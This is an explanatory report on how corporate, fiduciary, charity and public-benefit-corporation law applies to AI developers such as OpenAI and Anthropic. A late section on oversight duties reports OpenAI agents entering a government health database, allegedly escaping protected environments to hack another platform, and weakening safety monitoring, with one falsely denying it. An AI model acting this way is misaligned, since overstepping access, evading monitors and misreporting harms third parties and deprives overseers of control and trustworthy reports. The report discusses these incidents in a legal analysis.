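# Corporate, fiduciary and charitable law and the missions of AI developers

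## The legal forms of AI companies and who answers to whom

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems state that they exist to benefit humanity, and some have chosen unusual legal forms to support that claim. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026, but a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors. Company, trust, charity and tax law determine how much these arrangements oblige anyone to do. Most of the doctrines are far older than AI, and courts have applied them to AI companies only a few times.

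Suppose a company has trained a model that would earn it billions of dollars, but its board comes to believe the model is too dangerous to release. What does the law require, permit or forbid the board to do?

American company law mostly permits the directors of an ordinary business corporation to withhold a model they consider unsafe. No general rule obliges them to sell a particular product, and they can usually cite lawsuits, regulation or the company's reputation as reasons why caution serves the shareholders too. They run a legal risk if they announce that they are sacrificing the shareholders' interests for everyone else's. Company law does not oblige them to withhold the model either, unless releasing it would break some other law. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, the board can give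 weight to safety without having to claim that safety is profitable. The directors of a charity must put its purpose first, so a charity devoted to safe AI might have a legal duty to stop a release that its directors thought would defeat that purpose.

It is not always clear who inside the company would make the decision. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, whether Anthropic's prospectus reserves such a choice for the board. Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for that. By default, company law gives the board final authority over the business, and that rule would presumably apply, though boards leave most product decisions to executives. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under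 a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a committee of the parent charity can overrule that decision even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

### Corporations, charities and trusts

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. It can hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its founders create it by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state. The charter sets the corporation's purpose and the rights attached to its shares. The bylaws set more detailed rules for matters such as meetings and committees, and the charter prevails if the two conflict.

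In a business corporation, the shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the company day to day. Shareholders do not give orders to the directors or the officers. An investor who dislikes a product launch can vote against the directors at the next election, sell the shares or, in some circumstances, go to court, but cannot order the company to cancel the launch.

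A share normally carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but a charter can separate them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of Anthropic stock. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them. Two other classes consist of a single share each, with a great deal of voting power but no claim on profits. Anthropic's seven founders hold one of these shares through a company they jointly own, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds the other.

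A nonprofit corporation has directors and officers but no shareholders. It may make large profits but may not pay them out to the people who control it. If its purpose is charitable, the law reserves its property for that purpose. Because there are no shareholders to elect the board, the sitting directors commonly choose their successors.

A nonprofit may also own a business. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion in assets at the end of the year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Practically all of those assets were equity in the for-profit company the Foundation is supposed to restrain ($140.2 billion) and rights to further shares in it ($26.8 billion).

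Unlike a company, a trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property that they must use for named beneficiaries or a stated purpose. No particular person is entitled to the money in a charitable trust, so the state's attorney general is responsible for holding the trustees to its charitable purpose. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which has a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and its key asset is a single share.

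### What directors owe, and who can complain

Directors and officers have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act carefully and loyally for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. The duty of care largely requires preparation. A board deciding whether to release the dangerous model would have to read the safety evaluations, question the people who ran them and take enough time to discuss the results. The duty of loyalty rules out self-interest and bad faith. A director who votes for release to collect a bonus tied to the launch date has a conflict of interest, and so does one who votes to withhold the model because she has money in a competitor. Directors of a nonprofit also have a duty of obedience, which requires them to keep to the charitable purpose.

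Courts rarely ask whether a board decided well. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors who were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith decided properly. The rule does not favour safety, because it would protect a board that studied a model's dangers whether it then withheld or released the model.

Even a clear breach of duty may have no consequences in court unless someone with standing, the legal right to bring the claim, sues. Shareholders of a business corporation can have standing, but a member of the public who fears that the model will help someone build a weapon does not, because the directors do not owe their duties to her. She might have a claim under other laws if the model injured her, but by then the company would already have released it.

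### Why Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but the law governing their directors is mainly Delaware's. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state that issued a corporation's charter to relations among the corporation, its directors, its officers and its shareholders, wherever its offices are. Founders can therefore choose their company law by choosing where to incorporate. Most large American companies have chosen Delaware, which offers a flexible statute, many past decisions and a specialist court, the Court of Chancery, where judges decide corporate disputes without juries.

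California's employment and consumer laws also apply to companies that operate there, and its attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. This is why OpenAI had to deal with the attorneys general of two states when it changed its structure.

A company incorporated in Delaware can later move to another state. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns the AI developer xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024 to benefit from laws friendlier to founders, according to New Space Economy's *SpaceX S-1 filing* (2026).

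### Four questions to ask of any structure

An outsider can learn fairly little from a company's legal label, and more from asking what its purpose is, who appoints its directors, who may sue, and who may change its rules. These questions need to be considered together because a weakness in one area can largely undo a strength in another. For example, a purpose clause does not bind anybody for long if the majority shareholder can delete it next month.

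A mission on a website has much less legal force than one in a charter. Most business corporations have charters that allow any lawful activity, whatever the company's slogan. Anthropic's charter does name a public benefit, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" (quoted in loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation and the company share one mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. Both phrases are so broad that a board could defend withholding a dangerous model with medical uses as a benefit to humanity, but could also defend releasing it. The board could argue that the medical uses outweigh the risk, or that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead.

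The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group, says in its *November update* on the new structure that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but that its right to remove them is not exclusive. At Anthropic, the trust appoints four of the seven directors, while the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on the other three.

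SpaceX is much simpler, because Musk's expected share of the votes after its stock market listing would let him choose the whole board. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put that share at about 82.4%, and its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) put it at 83.6% two days later.

The power to appoint directors is indirect. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who want to release a dangerous model, but this is slower than a veto and works only if the trustees find out in time. Who the appointees are also matters. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two Foundation directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano,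 are non-voting observers on the company's board.

Staff and investors can also undo a decision that the law leaves to the board. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its legal right to fire Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence about how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model.

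Outsiders to a charity seldom have standing to sue, so they generally have to ask the attorney general to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that objected to OpenAI's restructuring plans petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI sent its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to the attorney general too. Shareholders of a business corporation start from a stronger position, but the company's own documents can weaken it. SpaceX requires its shareholders to arbitrate disputes, without juries or class actions, and New Space Economy reports that a shareholder needs $1 million of stock or 3% of the company to put forward a proposal.

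Amending a Delaware charter normally takes a board resolution followed by a majority of the votes. Where one person holds most of the votes, as at SpaceX, other shareholders cannot vote down an amendment. Anthropic's trust has more protection. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But the agreement that governs the trust was not public in October 2026, and loops suspected that it gives a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

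### How the main developers are organized

The best-known AI developers range from a charity's subsidiary to companies that one person controls. Google DeepMind and Meta are among the more conventional. Their parent companies have dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes per share than others, and The Next Web (2026) describes this design as common among large American technology companies. Moon (2026) reports that the former xAI business has been called SpaceXAI since July 2026. Its parent's mission, quoted in Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026), is mostly about space.

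| Developer | Legal form | Who controls it | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC with publicly traded shares | LTBT elects four of seven directors; founders have 50.1% of most other votes | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit |
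| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a business corporation | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes (as of 2025) | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity |
| Meta | Business corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes (as of 2025) | Human connection and, since 2025, "personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Part of SpaceX, a Texas business corporation | Elon Musk, with over 80% of the votes | Make life multiplanetary and understand the universe |
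| Mistral | French simplified joint-stock company | Founders and outside investors; the chip-equipment maker ASML held about 11% (as of 2025) | Put frontier AI in everyone's hands |
| DeepSeek | Chinese limited liability company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng (as of 2025) | Pursue artificial general intelligence |

### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI has changed its form more often than any other company in the table. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could raise money from investors but capped their profits. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares, because investors at the scale it now needed wanted conventional equity. OpenAI completed a revised version of the plan, its recapitalization, on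 October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control with a stake of about 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that the profit caps disappeared and every holder now has regular stock that rises in value with the company. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for its own stock market listing, though *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that it had not decided when to go ahead.

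## What directors of an ordinary company owe, and to whom

Critics of AI companies often argue that the law itself stops an ordinary corporation from putting safety first. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and to nobody else.
2. Serving the shareholders means making as much profit as possible.
3. Safety measures, such as delaying a release to run more tests, reduce profit.
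4. Courts will hold directors liable if they choose the less profitable course.
5. So directors must put profit before safety.

Delaware courts hold that directors must act for the benefit of shareholders, but they rarely penalize a board for choosing the less profitable of two courses. The duty matters mainly when directors openly say they are not trying to benefit shareholders, when they sell the company, and when they knowingly let it break the law.

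### Whom the directors serve

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery reviewed two centuries of cases and found that directors owe their duties to the corporation for the benefit of its own stockholders. Employees, customers and even the creditors of a company close to bankruptcy have to rely on their contracts and regulation. Directors may look after these groups if they expect doing so to benefit the stockholders in the end. Laster thought this gave directors a good deal of discretion, since a company that becomes a pariah by harming the wider economy will not create lasting value for its owners.

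This view, shareholder primacy, has many academic opponents. Lynn Stout, a law professor, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that American law does not oblige directors to maximize shareholder value, because courts leave them free to do otherwise. She and the economist Margaret Blair had earlier argued in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999) that employees and others, as well as shareholders, commit skills and money that they cannot easily withdraw from a firm, and that the board's job is to mediate among all of them. More than thirty states have moved partway towards this position by passing constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of employees, customers and communities. Delaware has no such statute for ordinary corporations, and the statutes elsewhere generally give those groups no right to sue.

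Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, shared many of Stout's concerns but disagreed with her about the law. In articles from 2012 and 2015 that Laster quotes, he insisted that directors must treat stockholder welfare as their only end, and told reformers to seek stronger regulation instead. By 2021 his view of the existing law had not changed, but he doubted that politics would produce stronger regulation, partly because companies use their power to weaken it, and he wanted more firms to become public benefit corporations.

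Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita raised a more practical objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argued that directors who are free to protect other groups still have little reason to do so, because their pay and their seats depend on shareholders. With Kobi Kastiel, they later examined more than a hundred private equity takeovers in states with constituency statutes. Corporate leaders had negotiated gains for shareholders and often for themselves, but very little for employees or anyone else. Takeovers are an unusual setting, with a lot of money at stake, but the finding suggests that merely permitting directors to consider the public would not do much for AI safety.

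### Where the duty constrains a board

Directors can serve shareholders without maximizing this year's profit. Laster explains that shareholders' capital stays in the company indefinitely by default, so directors should focus on its long-term value. Whether a safety measure reduces that value is a question of fact, and often it will not. For example, extra tests might cost a few months' sales but prevent a ruinous accident.

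Judges rarely try to answer such questions themselves, because of the business judgment rule. Laster illustrates the rule's breadth with a 2010 case in which a company bought out its retirees' shares for $162.46 each, shortly before a sale that paid the remaining shareholders around $700 a share. Delaware's Supreme Court found no breach of duty. Laster adds that the directors could just as properly have let the retirees keep their shares if they believed current employees would notice and work harder.

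The usual authority for the opposite view is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although the company had large cash reserves, and the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of it, sued. Ford could have argued that cheaper cars and well-paid workers would make the company richer, but under a cross-examination that Kawaguchi (2014) reproduces, he stood by an earlier statement that he did not believe "we should make such awful profits on our cars". The court ordered a large dividend and declared that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, a remark that Rhee (2023) considers gratuitous. But it refused to stop Ford's new factory, because judges are not business experts. Roe, in *Dodge v. Ford* (2021), suggests that Ford did have commercial reasons but could not reveal them. In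 his account, Ford was protecting a monopoly and needed his workers' support to keep it, and saying so in court would have damaged the brand.

Delaware's nearest equivalent is a case about craigslist, the classified advertising site, whose two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a community service. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), the opinion by Chandler, then head of the Court of Chancery, recounts that the auction company eBay owned 28.4% of craigslist when it launched a competing site in 2007. The controlling shareholders responded with several defensive measures. Chandler struck down one that would have made it ruinously expensive for eBay to buy more shares, because it was meant to preserve craigslist's culture and he did not accept that as a benefit to stockholders. But he upheld a change to board elections that took away eBay's power to choose a director. That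 change had an ordinary business purpose, keeping confidential information from a competitor, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Chandler wrote that people who choose a for-profit corporation must try to benefit its stockholders, in a passage that opens *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017): "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." Another law firm, Morris James, said more bluntly in its *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) that people who want to run their company as a hobby should not take investors' money.

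The duty is strictest when a company is for sale. In *Revlon* (1986), the board of a cosmetics company favoured one bidder partly because he had promised to support the price of the company's notes. Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors who have decided on a cash sale must get the best price for the stockholders. Protecting noteholders might help a company borrow later, but stockholders who have sold their shares for cash will not share in that benefit.

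### A six-month delay

Suppose an ordinary Delaware company worth $100 billion is ready to release a model. Its safety team wants another six months of tests, which would cost $2 billion in lost profit. The team estimates a 2% chance that releasing the model now would lead to a disaster that bankrupts the company, and thinks the tests would halve that chance. For the shareholders, avoiding a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is worth $1 billion, or half the cost of the delay.

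One board votes for the delay anyway. It records in its minutes that the estimates are very rough and that business customers will pay more over time for models they trust. A shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose, because the business judgment rule would keep the court from redoing the calculation.

Another board votes for the same delay but announces that the shareholders have made enough money, and that it is giving up $1 billion of their wealth for humanity's sake. Henry Ford made the same mistake. A court could find that the directors acted in bad faith, in the legal sense of pursuing an end other than the corporation's benefit. A judge is very unlikely to order the company to release a model that its own safety team thinks is dangerous, so the more realistic risk is a claim for damages that ends in a settlement.

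Careful minutes help directors, but the directors must also believe the reasons they record. If their private messages showed that customer trust was a pretext, they would be nearly as open to legal challenge as the board that disclaimed profit.

Now a rival offers $125 billion in cash for the company and plans to release the model immediately. The directors can still refuse. A court would look harder at their reasons than it did at the delay, but in the *Airgas* case of 2011 the Court of Chancery let a board block a bid that the board believed, after reasonable investigation, was below the company's long-term value. If the board instead decides to sell, and a second bidder offers $118 billion and promises to finish the tests, the directors must take the $125 billion under *Revlon* unless they doubt that the higher bidder can complete the purchase, because they may not spend $7 billion of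 the shareholders' money on the safety of outsiders.

### Harm that falls on other people

The calculation so far leaves out most of the damage. If the disaster did $1 trillion of harm, halving its probability would be worth $10 billion to the world, far more than the $2 billion cost of a delay. But the shareholders cannot lose more than the $100 billion their company is worth. The other $900 billion is an externality, a cost that falls on other people.

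James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, tried to make directors count such costs. Most of Meta's public shares belong to institutions that own a little of almost everything, so their returns depend mainly on the economy as a whole. They lose if Meta profits at the expense of the rest of the economy. McRitchie alleged that Meta had done this, for example by putting user engagement ahead of teenagers' mental health, and he noted that it had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021, compared with the $5 billion it cited for safety. He argued that because directors owe duties to shareholders, and shareholders diversify, directors must consider the whole economy. In the delayed-release example, that rule would make it very hard to justify releasing the model early.

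Laster dismissed the suit. He ruled that directors owe duties to stockholders only as holders of that company's shares, and need not consider what else those stockholders own. He also doubted that McRitchie's rule would work well, because diversified investors own shares in competing companies and might gain if those companies all cut output and raised prices, while the public lost. Laster agreed that externalities are a serious problem, but thought Delaware corporate law was the wrong tool for addressing them, because companies that disliked strict rules could incorporate in another state. Founders who agree with McRitchie can write his rule into their charter, for example with a clause that forbids lines of business that profit the company but harm the economy. An AI company could presumably use its charter to bar itself from releasing models that fail specified safety tests.

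### The duty of oversight

Directors' duties do favour safety in one respect. Delaware's courts treat a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit as disloyal to the company, even if the profit exceeds any fine. A line of cases that began in 1996 extends this principle to wilful inattention.

The first case concerned Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He did not expect many shareholders to win on this ground. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes him calling it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

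Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to break it. Directors can fail entirely to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it. Both require bad faith, so both breach the duty of loyalty. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that this affects whether directors can be made to pay damages. Delaware lets company charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and companies routinely include such a waiver, but it cannot cover disloyalty. Since 2022 companies have been able to give senior officers a similar waiver, though it does not apply to claims on the company's own behalf.

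*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for the risks that matter most. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee on food safety and no regular practice of discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and a board has to make a good-faith effort to monitor such a risk itself. The case reached trial only in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even after testimony that left the court with doubts about their reporting system.

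Boeing's shareholders relied on the same reasoning after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Their suit survived a motion to dismiss in 2021 and ended in a $237.5 million settlement, under which Boeing also created a board committee on aerospace safety.

Laster extended the duty to officers in 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. Officers are mainly responsible for their own area, so a head of safety who knowingly hid a model's failures from the board could be personally liable. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes this extension as still debated.

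The SolarWinds case of 2022 set a limit on directors' liability for poor oversight. Hackers had used the company's software to get into its customers' systems, and shareholders sued, claiming that the board had neglected cybersecurity. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law. Crime against a company is ordinarily a business risk, and the judge knew of no Delaware case that had held directors liable only for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine liability in an extreme case.

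### What a plaintiff must plead

An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. A shareholder can pursue it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, but must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Showing futility usually means showing that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The shareholder must do this with specific facts in the complaint, before being able to question witnesses or demand emails.

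Boeing's second case shows how hard this is. In January 2024 a door plug blew off one of its jets at 15,000 feet, because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Zurn, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), dismissed the shareholders' suit that August. On her account, a complaint of this kind must show that:

- warnings actually reached the directors
- the warnings pointed to lawbreaking or to serious harm to the company, rather than to the general risks of the business
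- the danger resembled what later went wrong
- the directors knew that they had to act and consciously did not.

The plaintiffs had filled ninety-five pages with reports to Boeing's board about inexperienced workers, defective parts and poor record-keeping. Zurn saw "yellow flags" that managers were already working on. The safety committee set up under the earlier settlement had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and she did not want to turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Her concern is sensible, but it means a board can protect itself fairly well by receiving many reports, even if the problems persist. Boeing's figures showed no meaningful improvement in one kind of false record-keeping from 2021 to 2023. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes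 the ruling as stricter towards plaintiffs than other recent ones. In January 2026, for example, the same court had let an oversight claim about sexual misconduct proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

Plaintiffs get most of their facts through section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets shareholders inspect company records. Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025) reports that Zurn held, at an earlier stage of the Boeing case, that they must draft their complaint from those records alone. In March 2025, after several prominent companies had left the state or threatened to, Delaware narrowed the right of inspection with Senate Bill 21. Shareholders can now normally see formal documents such as board minutes, the papers given to directors and annual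 accounts. To get anything more, they must usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. The bill also lets controlling shareholders shield many deals with their own companies from challenge by winning the approval of either independent directors or the other shareholders, whereas the courts had often expected both.

In a suit about AI, this would put the most revealing material largely out of the plaintiff's reach. A researcher's message warning that a model had evaded its monitors, for example, would probably stay hidden unless someone had passed it to the board. Minutes that omit a subject can still help a plaintiff, as they did in the Blue Bell case, by suggesting that the directors never discussed it.

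### Is model safety mission critical?

The comparison with Blue Bell is close for a company whose main product is an AI model, but weaker for Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. After SolarWinds, plaintiffs must show more than that a risk is central to the business, and they do best when they can point to a breach of law. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, by the law firm Akin, notes that other fields have rules that give boards a baseline, while regulation of AI is fragmented.

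Two state laws give directors of AI companies some legal reason to keep their companies' safety commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for these companies. The laws matter more to directors because a broken safety commitment, which used to be a business failing at most, can now be a breach of law, and the business judgment rule does not protect directors who knowingly allow such a breach. However, companies write their own frameworks,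 so a vague framework exposes the board to less legal risk than a strict one.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026). Shareholders have started to bring derivative suits about AI, but mostly over what companies used to train their models. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes one against Adobe's leaders in April, and its *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026) describes one against Microsoft's in June. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* covers a similar suit against Apple's leaders in August. In November a shareholder sued 13 Alphabet directors and officers over pirated datasets and the collection of voiceprints, as Bot Mutiny's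 *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports. The focus on training data makes legal sense because copyright infringement is illegal, while training a model that later behaves dangerously usually is not.

A case over OpenAI's misbehaving agents would be harder. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, but its directors have the same duty of oversight. Fortune counted 19 incidents that the company had published by October 16, 2026. In one, an agent got into an Australian government health database in June, and Information Age reported that the government did not hear of it until September. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several nonprofits filed against OpenAI and its competitors, alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from their protected environments in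 July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Later in October, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had weakened its safety monitoring, including one in which the agent then falsely denied it.

The nonprofits cannot bring an oversight claim because they are not suing as shareholders, but an investor or employee who holds shares could try. The directors could hardly claim not to know about incidents that OpenAI had published, and the attacks on its monitoring are more specific than the warnings Boeing's board received. But OpenAI would answer, as Boeing did, that the reports show a system that works. The shareholder would also struggle to show a breach of SB 53. The statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring,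 but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hacking is a crime, but prosecutors generally have to prove intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts unprompted.

A suit over the incidents so far would therefore probably fail. One over a later disaster would be stronger if board papers showed that directors had read about agents disabling their monitors, knew the company was not following its published framework, and did nothing.

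## Public benefit corporations and the duty to balance

If the AI company up for sale were a Delaware public benefit corporation, its board could reject the $125 billion bid and accept the lower one from the buyer who promises to finish the safety tests. It could also delay a release to benefit humanity and openly give that as its reason. But the law would protect the directors almost as well if they took the higher bid or released the model early, and members of the public could not challenge either choice as a failure to balance.

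Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The rules are short, filling sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation statute, under the heading *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code. Section 361 applies the rest of Delaware's corporation law to these companies, so their directors also have the ordinary duties of care, loyalty and oversight.

### Three interests and no weights

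A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and almost anything qualifies. Section 362 covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than the shareholders as shareholders. Section 365(a) then requires the board to balance:

- the shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects
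- the public benefit named in the charter.

The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. The six-month delay, for example, would cost the shareholders $1 billion overall and spare everyone else an expected $9 billion of harm. A board that counted every dollar equally would delay. If it instead gave the shareholders' dollars more than nine times the weight of other people's, it would release the model now, and section 365(a) does not forbid that weighting. But a board that refused to consider outsiders at all would breach the duty, at least formally.

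### Who may sue

The people whose interests the board must balance cannot enforce the duty. Under section 365(b), a person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct does not give directors a duty to that person. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, for example, but no one can sue on that basis.

Only shareholders can, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company's shares trade on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. For a company the size of Anthropic the difference is enormous. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so 2% would be worth about $30 billion. The $2 million alternative works out at:

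$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{\$83} \approx 24{,}097 \text{ shares}$$

The offering alone covered 1.127 billion shares when it closed (Anthropic, 2026), so a plaintiff would need about one in every 47,000 of those. Shareholders can also pool their holdings, and a hundred people with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000 per person, would qualify. The number of shares needed falls as the price rises, because the statute uses the market value on the day of filing. Anthropic's chief financial officer reported selling shares on November 27 for about $90 to $92 (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). At $90, the threshold is roughly 22,200 shares.

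Many of Anthropic's employees probably own enough stock individually to sue, and they would know more than an outside investor about what the board had seen. Anthropic's trust apparently could not sue because it holds only one share, but it can replace the directors it elects.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so the full 2% threshold applies. Judging by the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, 2% of the company was worth nearly $11 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation and Microsoft hold far more than that, but hardly any employee could. A stock market listing would cut the threshold to $2 million and, in this one respect, make OpenAI's directors easier to hold to account.

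Plaintiffs who sue on the company's behalf must also meet the usual conditions for derivative suits. For example, they must have held shares at the time of the board conduct they are challenging, so a campaigner cannot buy $2 million of stock after a reckless release and then bring a derivative suit over it.

### Why the suit would probably fail

Section 365(b) treats directors as satisfying their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule written into statute.

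For thirteen years, courts had almost no occasion to apply the duty to balance. According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, there was no direct case law on PBCs until July 29, 2026. (Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its listing.) On that day, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed a suit about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

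Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, took the facts from the shareholders' complaint. MPower's loan agreements required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million. In return they wanted the right to convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at a price eventually set at $2.25, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round in 2021. The conversion would give them nearly 85% of the company. MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock demanded one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote.

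The plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of MPower, so they met the threshold in section 367. They argued that the committee should have looked harder for a better offer. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty under *Revlon* to get the best price, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict the duty to balance. He did not decide whether, when control changes hands, a court should still ask if the directors balanced the interests reasonably, because the plaintiffs could not overcome section 365(b) in any case.

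The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. Cook ruled that they could not show it was uninformed by complaining about price alone, because PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests. He equated the requirement about sound judgment with the test for corporate waste, which requires that a company "get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower had received the cash it needed. The plaintiffs argued in a later brief that the committee had not balanced anything, but Cook found this argument late and unsupported by facts. He pointed out that they could have asked for the company's records first.

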